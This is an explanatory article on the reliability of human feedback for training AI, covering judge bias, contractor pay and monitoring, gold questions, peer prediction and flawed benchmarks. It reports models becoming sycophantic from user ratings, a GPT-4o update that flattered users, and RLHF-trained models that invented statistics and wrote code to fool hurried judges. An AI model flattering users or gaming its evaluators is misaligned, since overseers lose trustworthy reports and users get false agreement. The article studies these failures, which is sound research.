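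Some comparisons have no correct answer. If 84% of people prefer a brief reply about warfarin and 16% want the full explanation, two people chosen at random will also agree 73% of the time. The arithmetic is the same as when 16% of judgements are errors, but here the 16% simply have a different preference. A majority vote of three will usually match what most people like, and a model trained on such votes will learn to disregard the minority's preference. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that where people disagree about how a model should behave, developers should involve the groups it will affect.

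### Weighting judges by reliability

A majority vote gives the pharmacist and a careless guesser equal weight. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each judge's reliability without knowing the correct answers. They had in mind medical records, in which several clinicians may record different things about the same patient.

1. Take the majority choice on each item as a provisional answer.
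2. Estimate how often each judge makes each kind of mistake, measured against the provisional answers.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to judges who seem reliable.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

In the simplest case, with two equally likely answers and judges who are no more prone to one mistake than the other, a judge who is right with probability p gets a weight of

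log(p / (1 − p))

A judge who is right 95% of the time has a weight of 2.9, and one who is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85. One pharmacist at 95% would outvote three generalists at 70%, but not four. A judge who guesses gets a weight of zero. One who is reliably wrong gets a negative weight, so the method can still use their votes.

The method shares the main weakness of majority voting, because it assumes that judges make independent mistakes. If most of the judges believe that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, the provisional answers will be wrong. The pharmacist will look unreliable because she keeps disagreeing with those answers, so the next round will give her less weight. Gold questions with answers confirmed by a specialist can prevent this if they cover the subject the other judges are wrong about.

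The method also needs several judgements of many items, whereas most comparisons in the OpenAI summarisation project had only one. The basic version gives each person the same reliability on every subject, so the pharmacist's good record on medicines would also give her judgements more weight on contract law. Where people disagree about values, the method will assign a high error rate to someone with unusual preferences. Fernandes and colleagues note that even groups of experts may disagree, and suggest asking judges for reasons as well as rankings. The reasons would help a developer distinguish mistakes from differences in values.

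### Length

Judges' best-known shared preference is for longer answers. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that contractors' ratings rose with length until repetition became a problem. But *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that the answers people chose were only slightly longer than those they rejected.

A reward model can exaggerate people's preference for longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues had contractors improve summaries with small edits, then tested how often other people and the reward model preferred the improved versions. People did so 84% of the time and the reward model 83%. When the edit had made the summary shorter, people still preferred it 76% of the time, but the reward model did so only 63% of the time.

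Preferring a longer answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because it may contain more useful content. *JudgmentBench* (2026) shows how hard it is to separate a preference for length from a preference for quality. It constructed outputs of different quality, and the better of two was almost always the longer. Always choosing the longer output would have picked the better one 99.3% of the time, whereas the human judges did so 66.9% of the time, so they weren't judging by length alone. In a follow-up, 12 of the judges made 300 further judgements of pairs in which the weaker output was longer than the excellent one. This still could not isolate the effect of length, because lengthening an answer may also change its quality.

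Judges' preference for longer answers could be dangerous in medicine. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning answers in comparisons of clinical advice were systematically longer, and that answers that won more often tended to score worse on safety-critical criteria. Models used as judges also favour longer answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), doubling the length of a medical answer was associated with a rank 1.3 places better, and up to 3 places better in long conversations.

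### Confident tone

Hosking and colleagues tested the effect of tone directly by giving models hidden instructions to answer authoritatively or cautiously, or no instruction about tone. One group of contractors rated the answers' quality from 1 to 5, and another marked specific kinds of error. The researchers then checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error to estimate the true rates. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, that the contractors and the researchers each marked as factually wrong.

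| Instruction on tone | Contractors | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The contractors got the order of the three groups backwards. They reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which had the most. The cautious answers, which had the fewest, tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

Inattention is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers had hidden some answers to a different question among the ordinary ones, and contractors rated them lower over 97% of the time. But contractors also marked these answers as factually wrong more often, although a statement's truth doesn't depend on the question. They seem to have formed an overall impression and let it influence their other ratings. The instructions asked them to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but they were paid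 60 pence a pair and earned a median of more than £13 an hour, which means they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair.

Factual errors also had little effect on the overall ratings, which fell most when a model refused a reasonable request. Assertiveness and quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68 (1 would be a perfect match). This may be partly because good answers sound assertive, so it doesn't prove that tone raised the ratings. Hosking and colleagues checked the answers themselves, despite having a stake in their hypothesis, and they tested models from 2023.

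In 2022, Anthropic found that its contractors often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work, although one click would have revealed this. Its reward model gave a high score to a polished but inaccurate explanation of US presidential elections, and a much lower score to an admission of not knowing.

### Agreement with the user

People's choices may also contribute to flattery and unwarranted agreement, which researchers call sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined 15,000 of Anthropic's comparisons. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A regression then estimated how each feature affected the chance that people would choose an answer.

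No single feature changed the probability that a response was chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the strongest features, though not always the strongest, and truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen. Together, the 23 features predicted 71.3% of choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model did.

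In a second experiment, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions, and five contractors chose between a reply that explained the mistake and one that persuasively agreed with it. The contractors could not look anything up, and they were not the users who held the belief. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The reward model for Claude 2 rated the flattering reply higher almost half the time for the hardest misconceptions. It also rated flattery above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Sharma and colleagues had selected the flattering replies for their persuasiveness, so the test was more severe than ordinary conversations.

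*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) complicates the explanation, since users are often right and a good answer should then agree with them. The study examined three collections of human choices at Meta. A grader model, which had matched people's labels on about 92% of test items, scored how far each answer agreed with the user and judged whether the user's claim was valid. The gap below is the share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

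| Collection | Who chose | Overall gap | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, from Anthropic | Contractors acting as users | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 points | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Contractors in five countries | +1.5 points | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three collections. In Anthropic's data, which Sharma and colleagues had also used, people favoured agreement mostly where the user was right. That weakens the idea that contractors simply reward flattery, although a model could still learn just that agreement is rewarded. The website's users, by contrast, strongly favoured agreement with unsound claims about morals and relationships, and the gap widened from 7.8 to 16.3 points as the stakes rose. The collections differ in their questions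 and instructions as well as their judges, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the difference.

### The GPT-4o update

Users' ratings contributed to the flattery in the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. Together with other changes, the new reward weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

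The tests before release did not catch the problem. Automatic evaluations and a trial with a small number of users both looked good, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers had told the company that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over these comments and released the model.

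It later called this the wrong decision and said it would block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when its metrics looked good. The user trial had the same weakness as the thumbs-up reward, because both measured whether people liked the replies. A person may enjoy hearing that a bad plan is brilliant and regret the plan a month later. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

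The testers' comments contained information that the ratings lacked, but the comments were vague. Nobody had explicitly named sycophancy, and "slightly off" would have given a model little to correct. The account is OpenAI's own early assessment and doesn't measure how much the thumbs-up reward contributed compared with the other changes.

### Are experts more reliable?

Expertise should help most when an answer may contain errors that non-experts miss. The results on tone offer some support for this, since the researchers found about two to eleven times as many factual errors as the contractors did. But the researchers were experts in evaluating language models, not in the subjects of the answers, and they checked carefully, so some of their advantage may have come from spending more time rather than knowing more.

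In a linguistics study, *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) had 24 students label sentences from TED talks according to whether they expressed an emotion, a moral judgement or an appreciation of something. The students had a semester of training but did not reach high agreement. Language models agreed more with an experienced linguist than with the students. This suggests the linguist applied the categories more consistently, but the study had only one expert, so it can't show whether another would have agreed. It also didn't test judgements of AI answers.

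Expertise made no visible difference in judging summaries, a task any careful reader can do. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points) and with contractors 77% of the time (±2 points), so the two rates are hardly distinguishable.

Experts make many mistakes even where answers are objectively right or wrong. FrontierMath is a test of several hundred original maths problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, which typically take a specialist several hours to solve. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* says that the corrected version of 12 June, released after human checks, addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

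According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. Problems in the hardest group needed correction or removal about as often as the rest, with 19 of 50 affected. Where the reference answer was wrong, a model that solved the problem correctly would have lost the point.

The 42% shows that experts can vet each other's work and still miss many errors. Here, AI helped to find them, and people then had to decide which of its objections were correct. Writing a research-level problem with a single checkable answer is much harder than comparing two replies, and a generalist could not have done it at all, so the 42% is not the error rate of an expert comparing replies.

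## What do pay and monitoring give contractors reason to do?

The mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath's problems made mistakes despite trying to get them right. Contractors may also make mistakes because their pay doesn't cover the time it takes to be careful. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The principal pays for work whose quality it can't observe directly, and the agent decides how much effort to put in. An AI developer wants the pharmacist to read both replies, think about the warfarin and choose the better one. But it receives only an "A" or a "B", so it can't tell from her answer whether she did that or picked at random.

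Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, explain why comparisons are especially hard to check. People can have good reasons to prefer different answers, so an unusual choice is not necessarily careless. The developer also can't trace a model's faults back to one contractor, because it trains the model on many people's choices together, often mixed with AI-generated data. Buyers therefore tend to pay for what they can count, such as tasks, hours and correct answers to gold questions. The researchers point to tiredness and lack of expertise rather than assuming that contractors mean to cheat, but they expect people to start guessing if nobody checks their work.

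### Pay by task, by hour and by volume

Suppose that comparing two long replies carefully takes ten minutes, and choosing at a glance takes two. With invented rates, a contractor would earn:

| How the vendor pays | Careful work | Hasty work |
|---|---|---|
| $5 a task | $30 an hour | $150 an hour |
| $30 an hour | $30 an hour | $30 an hour |
| $30 an hour, but for no more than 5 minutes a task | $15 an hour | $30 an hour |
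| $5 a task, plus $150 for 200 tasks in 24 hours | $30 an hour, with the bonus out of reach | $172.50 an hour |

A hasty contractor paid by task earns five times as much as a careful one. Hourly pay removes this advantage, but a contractor who leaves the clock running without working earns as much as one who works. Vendors respond with time limits and with screen monitoring, which has led to privacy complaints.

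A time limit again gives contractors a reason to rush. Victoria, the communications specialist who spoke to Bianet, said the client drastically cut the time allowed for each task and that she got no pay for tasks that ran over. Under such a rule, the careful worker in the table would earn nothing instead of $15 an hour.

Volume bonuses also give contractors a reason to rush. Thomas Le Bonniec of DiPLab told Reuters that Outlier had offered workers $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. That allows 7.2 minutes a task over the full 24 hours, 4.8 minutes over 16 hours, and 2.4 minutes over eight. The bonus averages 50 cents to $1 a task, but a worker who stops at 199 gets none of it. Someone with ten tasks left in the last hour has six minutes for each, after a very long day, and will miss out on up to $200 if they don't finish.

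Le Bonniec's figures come from interviews with workers and don't measure the quality of the work. Seven minutes is far too little time to invent a complex heart case, though it may be plenty for choosing between two short replies. Le Bonniec compared the scheme with the game-like incentives for which Italy's data protection authority fined the delivery company Glovo in 2021.

According to ADM+S, an Australian research centre, US platforms generally pay when a worker submits a task, while Chinese ones often pay only after the work passes an assessment. Payment after assessment gives people more reason to be careful, but it also means they go unpaid if an assessor wrongly rejects their work. Chinese workers often spend hours on tasks that earn them nothing.

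AlgorithmWatch reports that Outlier warns in some British job advertisements that it may pay less during "initial project onboarding". Contractors learn the guidelines during onboarding, so a lower rate gives them a reason to hurry through the instructions.

### How many online workers use AI?

A contractor can save even more time by giving the task to a chatbot. The available measurements of this practice come from ordinary online workers in 2023, not from specialists working for AI developers.

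Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made the first estimate of how often crowd workers use AI to do their tasks. They paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, $1 each to summarise a medical abstract in about 100 words. They trained a small model to tell ChatGPT's summaries from those that people had written for a 2019 study, before ChatGPT existed. Of the workers' 46 summaries, the model classified 21 (46%) as AI-made at the usual threshold and 15 (33%) at a stricter one. With so few summaries, the stricter estimate has an error range of 20% to 45%.

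Keystroke records supported the result. The model classified all five summaries typed without pasting as human-written. It classified 10 of the 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the original abstract as AI-made, which suggests that the pasted text came from a chatbot.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the task in July 2023 with 168 people on Prolific and estimated that about a third had used AI (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). They also tested ways to prevent this on another 720 people. The estimate was 27.6% without any restrictions. It fell to 15.9% when they directly asked people not to use AI and showed them the abstract as an image, so that they couldn't copy it. Merely asking people to write the summary in their own words made little difference.

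Asking workers afterwards whether they had used AI was unreliable. Of the 31 people who left nearly conclusive signs of it, such as stray text from ChatGPT's web page or an impossibly short completion time, only 11 admitted it. Trying to prevent AI use can also make it harder to detect. If a website blocks pasting, for example, researchers can no longer use pasting as a clue.

The AI-made summaries kept 40% of the abstracts' essential keywords, compared with 31% for the human ones, but they were also much more alike. They might satisfy a buyer who only wants good summaries. But AI developers often want to know what people consider important, and these summaries would give them several similar versions of a chatbot's view instead.

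These estimates can't be applied to a pharmacist writing rubrics in 2026, because summarising was unusually easy to hand to a chatbot, and both the tools and the rules have changed since 2023.

### AI use on commercial projects

Internal documents show that vendors on OpenAI's projects take contractors' use of AI seriously. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes instructions for people who review other contractors' work. Reviewers must not use AI themselves, including AI translation and the writing assistant Grammarly. They also must not use GPTZero or any other AI detector, because these tools "are not reliable". They should judge the overall pattern of a person's work and not tell the person why they suspect AI, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

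The ban on detectors makes sense when most people follow the rules. Suppose 500 of 10,000 contractors use AI, and a detector flags 90% of them but also 5% of everyone else. It will flag 450 people who used AI and 475 who didn't. Reviewers can make the same mistake. Cox reports that they look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, so a contractor who writes quickly and uses em dashes may attract suspicion. If nobody tells her the reason, she can't easily defend herself. A contractor who does use AI can wait ten minutes before submitting so that the work doesn't look too fast.

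Two of the three contractors on OpenAI projects who spoke to Cox said people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said it happened "all the time". Another contractor admitted to using AI and shared what they said was a termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which had hired two of Cox's sources, said it forbids language models on its projects and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

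New Scientist published similar interviews in June 2026, using false names. According to HuffPost Greece's summary, "Alice" said every company she had worked for banned AI and tried to catch people using it, but she didn't think they could stop it. She used a chatbot, told it to avoid the usual signs of AI writing, and felt no guilt. She argued that companies that want quality data should offer quality contracts instead of low pay and projects that end without warning.

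"Bob" used AI on Outlier's tasks, then was promoted to a job that included catching others who did the same. A forum post by Infrapink, which reproduces part of the article, says that Outlier tracked workers with Hubstaff, a program that takes screenshots at random times. In those screenshots, Bob found chatbots open in other browser tabs. Some workers had desktop folders whose names revealed that they were using AI. The screenshots can't show a chatbot on a second computer or a phone.

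"Carol" started using AI because she was terrified of losing her income and wanted to check that her work followed the guidelines. She then found it easier to put everything through a language model, and now uses one model to write fictional scenarios and another to create the files that go with them. Vendors dismiss contractors for using AI, but in her case the threat of dismissal for mistakes seems to have encouraged it.

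As with the interviews about working conditions, these accounts can't show how common the behaviour is or what share of the data it affects.

A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that they either chose between outputs at random or picked the worst on purpose. In the fuller quotation in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, they doubted this made much difference among hundreds of other raters, but said it felt like "getting paid to make AI worse".

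### What this could do to a model

The most dramatic possibility is model collapse, in which models trained on earlier models' output gradually lose information about the original data. Science News' *Turning to AI to train future AIs may be a bad idea* describes an experiment in which researchers trained each generation of a model on text from the previous one. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about 14th-century architecture by listing types of jackrabbit. But when the researchers kept some of the original data, the model deteriorated only slightly.

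AI developers don't train their models only on contractors' chatbot output, so their situation is closer to the milder experiment. HuffPost Greece reports that Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham called collapse the worst case and said it probably isn't happening in practice. He thinks even 10% human data is enough to prevent it. IBTimes Australia notes that the 404 Media investigation doesn't prove collapse in OpenAI's systems.

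A more likely harm is that the developer pays for an expert's judgement and gets a chatbot's without knowing it. If the chatbot's answer omits the danger of taking ibuprofen with warfarin, the comment that appears to come from a pharmacist will omit it too. The developer may then use that comment in training and teach another model the same mistake.

The harm from deliberate bad choices depends on how many people make them. Suppose a careful contractor picks the better reply in 84 of 100 comparisons and the worse in 16, a margin of 68. Someone who guesses has an average margin of zero. A saboteur with the same skill as the careful contractor, who always picks the reply they consider worse, has a margin of −68 and so cancels out one careful contractor. In a group of 100 where everyone else is careful, five saboteurs would reduce the total margin by 10%, and five guessers would reduce it by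 5%.

One saboteur among hundreds probably does little damage to the feedback overall. But most projects collect only one judgement of each comparison, so nobody else's choice corrects the saboteur's. If the saboteur is the only pharmacist on a project, the errors may all concern medicines.

### Gold questions and bonuses

Gold questions let a vendor pay for accuracy as well as speed. Suppose that working carefully costs a contractor $10 a batch in extra time and raises her chance of passing the gold questions from 50% to 90%. If B is the bonus for passing, care is worthwhile to her only when

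0.9B − 10 > 0.5B

or when B is more than $25. A $20 bonus would raise her expected pay by $8, which is less than the care costs her. The threat of removal works in much the same way, with future earnings in place of the bonus.

The vendor can offer a smaller bonus if its test separates careful contractors from guessers more reliably. Suppose a batch has ten gold questions, and a careful contractor gets each one right 90% of the time, while a guesser does so 50% of the time. With a pass mark of eight, 93% of careful contractors and 5% of guessers pass, and a bonus of about $12 is enough.

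Gold questions test whether an answer is right, not who produced it, so a contractor can pass them by using an AI tool. Suppose the tool passes 90% of the time, as careful work does, and costs her only $1 in time. She gets 0.9B − 10 by working carefully and 0.9B − 1 by using the tool, so the tool leaves her $9 better off whatever the bonus B. If the tool passes 80% of the time, she does better by working carefully only when the bonus is more than $90.

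Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that the questions should have nearly certain answers, because a wrong answer to a close call may be an honest difference of opinion. The questions should also look like ordinary tasks, so that people don't take special care over them. A vendor should have at least a few dozen, since people can learn to recognise a small set.

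The researchers looked for such questions by using a reward model to pick the comparisons whose outcome it could predict most confidently. Among the 10% of comparisons it was most confident about, the model matched people's choices more than 90% of the time in most of the six datasets. The researchers suggest having experts check the selected comparisons.

They then tested these realistic gold questions on 90 people on Prolific, against the obvious kind that surveys often use, such as "Please select the first option". For each kind, they compared how accurately people did ordinary tasks if they got every gold question right and if they missed at least one. The gap was larger with the realistic questions, so those were better at identifying careful workers.

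Comparisons that are easy for a reward model are probably also easy for a chatbot, so choosing questions this way may be good at catching people who guess but poor at catching people who use AI. The experiment didn't test this.

### How careful is careful enough?

A contractor can be careful with some tasks and guess on the rest. Suppose she must get 75 of 100 gold questions right to pass. If she is careful throughout, she gets about 90 right and almost always passes. If she is careful with 80% of the tasks and guesses on the rest, she gets about 82 right and still passes about 97% of the time. With the earlier figures, this saves her $2 of effort and lowers her expected $25 bonus by about 75 cents.

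This is the central result of the 2025 contract models. In an ordinary statistical test, adding questions makes mistakes about a person's quality disappear very quickly. But people who know the rules respond by reducing their effort towards the pass mark, where it is hard to tell whether they deserve the bonus. The buyer's loss, compared with an ideal contract in which it could see effort directly, shrinks only in proportion to

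1 / √(n × log n)

where n is the number of answers it checks. Going from 25 to 100 gold questions makes this figure about 2.4 times smaller.

*How Humans Help LLMs* compares this pass-or-fail bonus with pay that rises steadily with the score. Under the second scheme, the buyer's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so four times as many questions cut it to a quarter. Liu and Wang's team proved that no other kind of contract can shrink it at a faster rate. In the example, full care costs the contractor $10 and raises her score from 50 to 90, so slightly more than 25 cents for each correct gold answer would cover it. Unlike the pass mark, this pay would also give her a reason to be careful with the last 20% of tasks.

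These are results about rates, so they don't show which contract is better for a small number of questions. They also depend on several assumptions:

- Contractors dislike risk, and each additional step in quality costs them more effort than the last.
- The buyer gains less and less from each improvement in quality.
- A contractor takes care with the same probability on every task.
- When she doesn't take care, she chooses at random.

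The last assumption doesn't cover saboteurs, who make mistakes deliberately, or chatbot users, who may make fewer mistakes than an honest person.

Gold questions require known answers, which many comparisons don't have. A vendor can ask an expert to repeat some of the contractor's work, but on close calls this does little to distinguish careful contractors from guessers. If 60% of careful people prefer A and 40% prefer B, a careful expert will agree with a careful contractor 52% of the time and with a guesser 50% of the time. In Liu and colleagues' calculations, an expert would need to check 100 to 500 answers per contractor on three of four real datasets, even under optimistic assumptions. For a contractor who makes 1,000 comparisons a week, that is 10% to 50% of a week's work, and the vendor might do as well to hire the expert to make the comparisons instead.

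The researchers' cheaper alternative is to show the same person the same comparison twice. If she takes care with a share η of her tasks, and with probability δ she can't reproduce her own careful choice and guesses, the chance that her two answers match is

1/2 + η × (1 − δ) / 2

With δ at 0.1, a contractor who is always careful will repeat her own earlier choices 95% of the time, one who is careful 80% of the time will repeat them 86% of the time, and one who guesses will repeat them 50% of the time. This test doesn't penalise unusual preferences, because it compares each contractor only with herself. But it measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a contractor can get a perfect score by always choosing the longer reply, or the worse one.

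### Paying for informative agreement

Peer prediction is another way to pay for careful work without known answers. It compares contractors with one another. Simply paying people to agree would fail, since they could all choose A every time. A basic form of peer prediction therefore subtracts the agreement that would occur on unrelated tasks:

score = how often two people agree on the same task − how often their answers match on different tasks

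Suppose that A and B are equally likely to be the better reply. Two careful people who are each right 84% of the time agree on 73% of shared tasks, while their answers to different tasks match 50% of the time. Their score is the difference, 0.73 − 0.50 = 0.23. Two guessers score 0.50 − 0.50 = 0, and two people who always choose A score 1 − 1 = 0. Calculating these scores doesn't require knowing the right answers.

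This version fails when two people copy their choices from the same chatbot. They agree on every shared task but on only half of the unrelated ones, so they score 0.50, more than twice the careful pair's score.

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem. The buyer first asks language models to do the tasks, then measures how far workers agree beyond what the models' answers can explain. A simple version calculates the score separately for tasks where the chatbot chose A and tasks where it chose B. In the first group, the two people who copied the chatbot answer A every time, whether or not they share the task, so their score falls to zero.

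The careful pair still gets a positive score. If the chatbot is right 84% of the time, as they are, and everyone's mistakes are independent, each person will choose A on about 73% of the tasks where the chatbot chose A. On those tasks, their answers match 61% of the time when the tasks are different and 73% of the time when they are the same. Their score is the difference, 0.12.

Zhang and colleagues gave theoretical conditions under which their method works, and found that it reliably detected low-effort cheating in real crowdsourcing data. They designed it for tasks such as multiple-choice labelling, which leave no written text for an AI detector to examine. How well it works depends on the buyer having answers from models similar to those the contractors use. If two contractors share a model whose choices the buyer can't predict, the buyer may mistake their agreement for human insight.

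Collusion is a problem for peer prediction more generally. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models, scoring their answers without a stronger model as judge. Its theorems show that a single participant loses by deceiving, but they don't cover participants who deceive together.

Like Dawid and Skene's method, peer prediction penalises an expert who is right when the others share a mistake. A contractor who expects this may report what she thinks others will say. Peer prediction therefore suits tasks that careful people can usually get right, but is risky for tasks that need the specialist knowledge developers most want to buy.

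### Tests that keep only what models get wrong

Developers often want questions that current models get wrong, and some vendors base pay on how difficult a question is for the model. The British student who wrote problems for Outlier, for example, earned nothing for those that the model solved too quickly. This gives contractors a reason to write hard questions, but a model can also appear to fail because the answer key is wrong.

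Suppose that experts submit 100 questions, five of which have wrong keys. Models solve 90% of the other 95, and the organisers keep only the questions that models "fail". They keep 9.5 sound questions on average and all five with wrong keys, assuming that no model happens to match a wrong key. About a third of the test (34%) is then wrong:

5 / (5 + 9.5) = 0.34

A perfect model would score only 66%. The problem gets worse as models improve, even if the experts are just as careful as before. If models solved 97% of the sound questions, the organisers would keep fewer than three of them, and almost two-thirds of the test would be wrong.

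Something like this may have happened to *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test of 2,500 questions written by subject experts in dozens of fields. In July 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit of the test's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. FutureHouse used its own literature-searching agent and independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

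Ríos connects the errors to the organisers' rule of including only questions that leading models had failed. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers also spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to verify its answer fully. FutureHouse's figure is close to the 34% in the example only by coincidence, because nobody has published the share of wrong answer keys among the original submissions.

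The test's creators replied with their own expert review and a revised paper. By September 2025, they estimated that experts disagreed with 18% of the official answers in a biology, chemistry and health subset. They noted that this would rise to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, a rule they considered closer to FutureHouse's approach. Part of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% may therefore reflect different standards for calling an answer wrong, but even 18% is large for a test meant to separate the best models.

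FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks. Checking after the selection leaves experts fewer questions to examine, about 15 instead of 100 in the example. If they caught four of the five wrong answer keys and rejected no sound questions, the share of questions with wrong keys would fall from 34% to about 10%. They would also need to be paid for finding errors or confirming answers, since a fee for each approved question would give them a reason to approve it.

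## Can people still judge models that know more than they do?

Good pay and well-designed checks can make an expert careful, but they can't give her knowledge she lacks. Models already outscore physicians on HealthBench Professional, so developers increasingly ask people to judge work they could not have produced.

Training on feedback rewards whatever convinces the judge, so it reliably rewards the truth only when the judge can tell what is true. In 2017, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping an object without actually grasping it.

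Suppose a model's answers are right with probability c, and a judge approves right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability f. The share of answers she approves is

approval = c × a + (1 − c) × f

If half of a model's answers are right, and a contractor approves 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, she approves 60% overall. If training makes 70% of the answers right, her approval rate rises to 68%. It also rises to 68%, and the model gets the same reward, if training leaves accuracy unchanged but makes the wrong answers convincing enough that she approves 56% of them.

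If a judge approves a fraction a of right answers and a fraction f of wrong ones, each percentage point of accuracy that the model gains raises its approval rate by a − f points. A pharmacist judging advice on common medicines might approve 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, so each point of accuracy adds 0.85 points of approval. If a judge approves right and wrong answers equally often, greater accuracy doesn't raise approval, and the model can raise it only by being more persuasive.

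### Training on approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for this effect in two small models with about 7 billion parameters each (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). One model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote Python programs to solve problems it was given.

The researchers trained the reading model using either a reward model built for that task or a general one based on choices from the public website Chatbot Arena. For programming, they first watched people check code. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem.

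People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The 35 judges of the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run the code. Both groups earned more for judging correctly.

| Task | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Share of wrong answers approved |
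|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, judges ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

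The judges were no less diligent with the trained models' work. They used the full three minutes in both reading conditions, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. But the trained reading model invented statistics and quotations, and argued consistently for wrong answers, whereas the earlier model had sometimes contradicted itself. The trained programming model wrote convoluted code. One of its programs passed every test the judge thought of but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

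A passage of 5,000 tokens has roughly 3,750 words and would take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, but the judges had only three minutes. The results therefore apply to hurried judges, and the researchers did not test how more time or greater expertise would change the results.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, found a more serious problem in the code. The training program had cut the passages to fewer than 500 tokens, which left 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable, according to a check with GPT-4o. The reward model was not given the passage at all, so it could only reward arguments that sounded plausible.

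They repeated the version with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passages and used a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or the version with the task-specific reward model. For programming, they reported that the training program had cut short about a third of the problems, but did not run a corrected experiment. Wen's team told them it had limited the information deliberately, because human judges also see only part of the evidence.

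The human results still show that people short of time can approve more wrong answers after a model has been trained to sound right, but they are now weak evidence that ordinary post-training produces such a model. Both sets of results fit the formula. Training rewards accuracy only when the reward model can see the passage, because without it the reward model scores right and wrong answers about equally. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in products trained on users' ratings, as GPT-4o was.

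### How persuasive are current models?

The small models of 2024 were poor persuaders by current standards. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a paper from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of AI. In the study, 6,923 people held text conversations with an AI model or a person. In most of the experiments, each participant rated a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after their partner argued for it.

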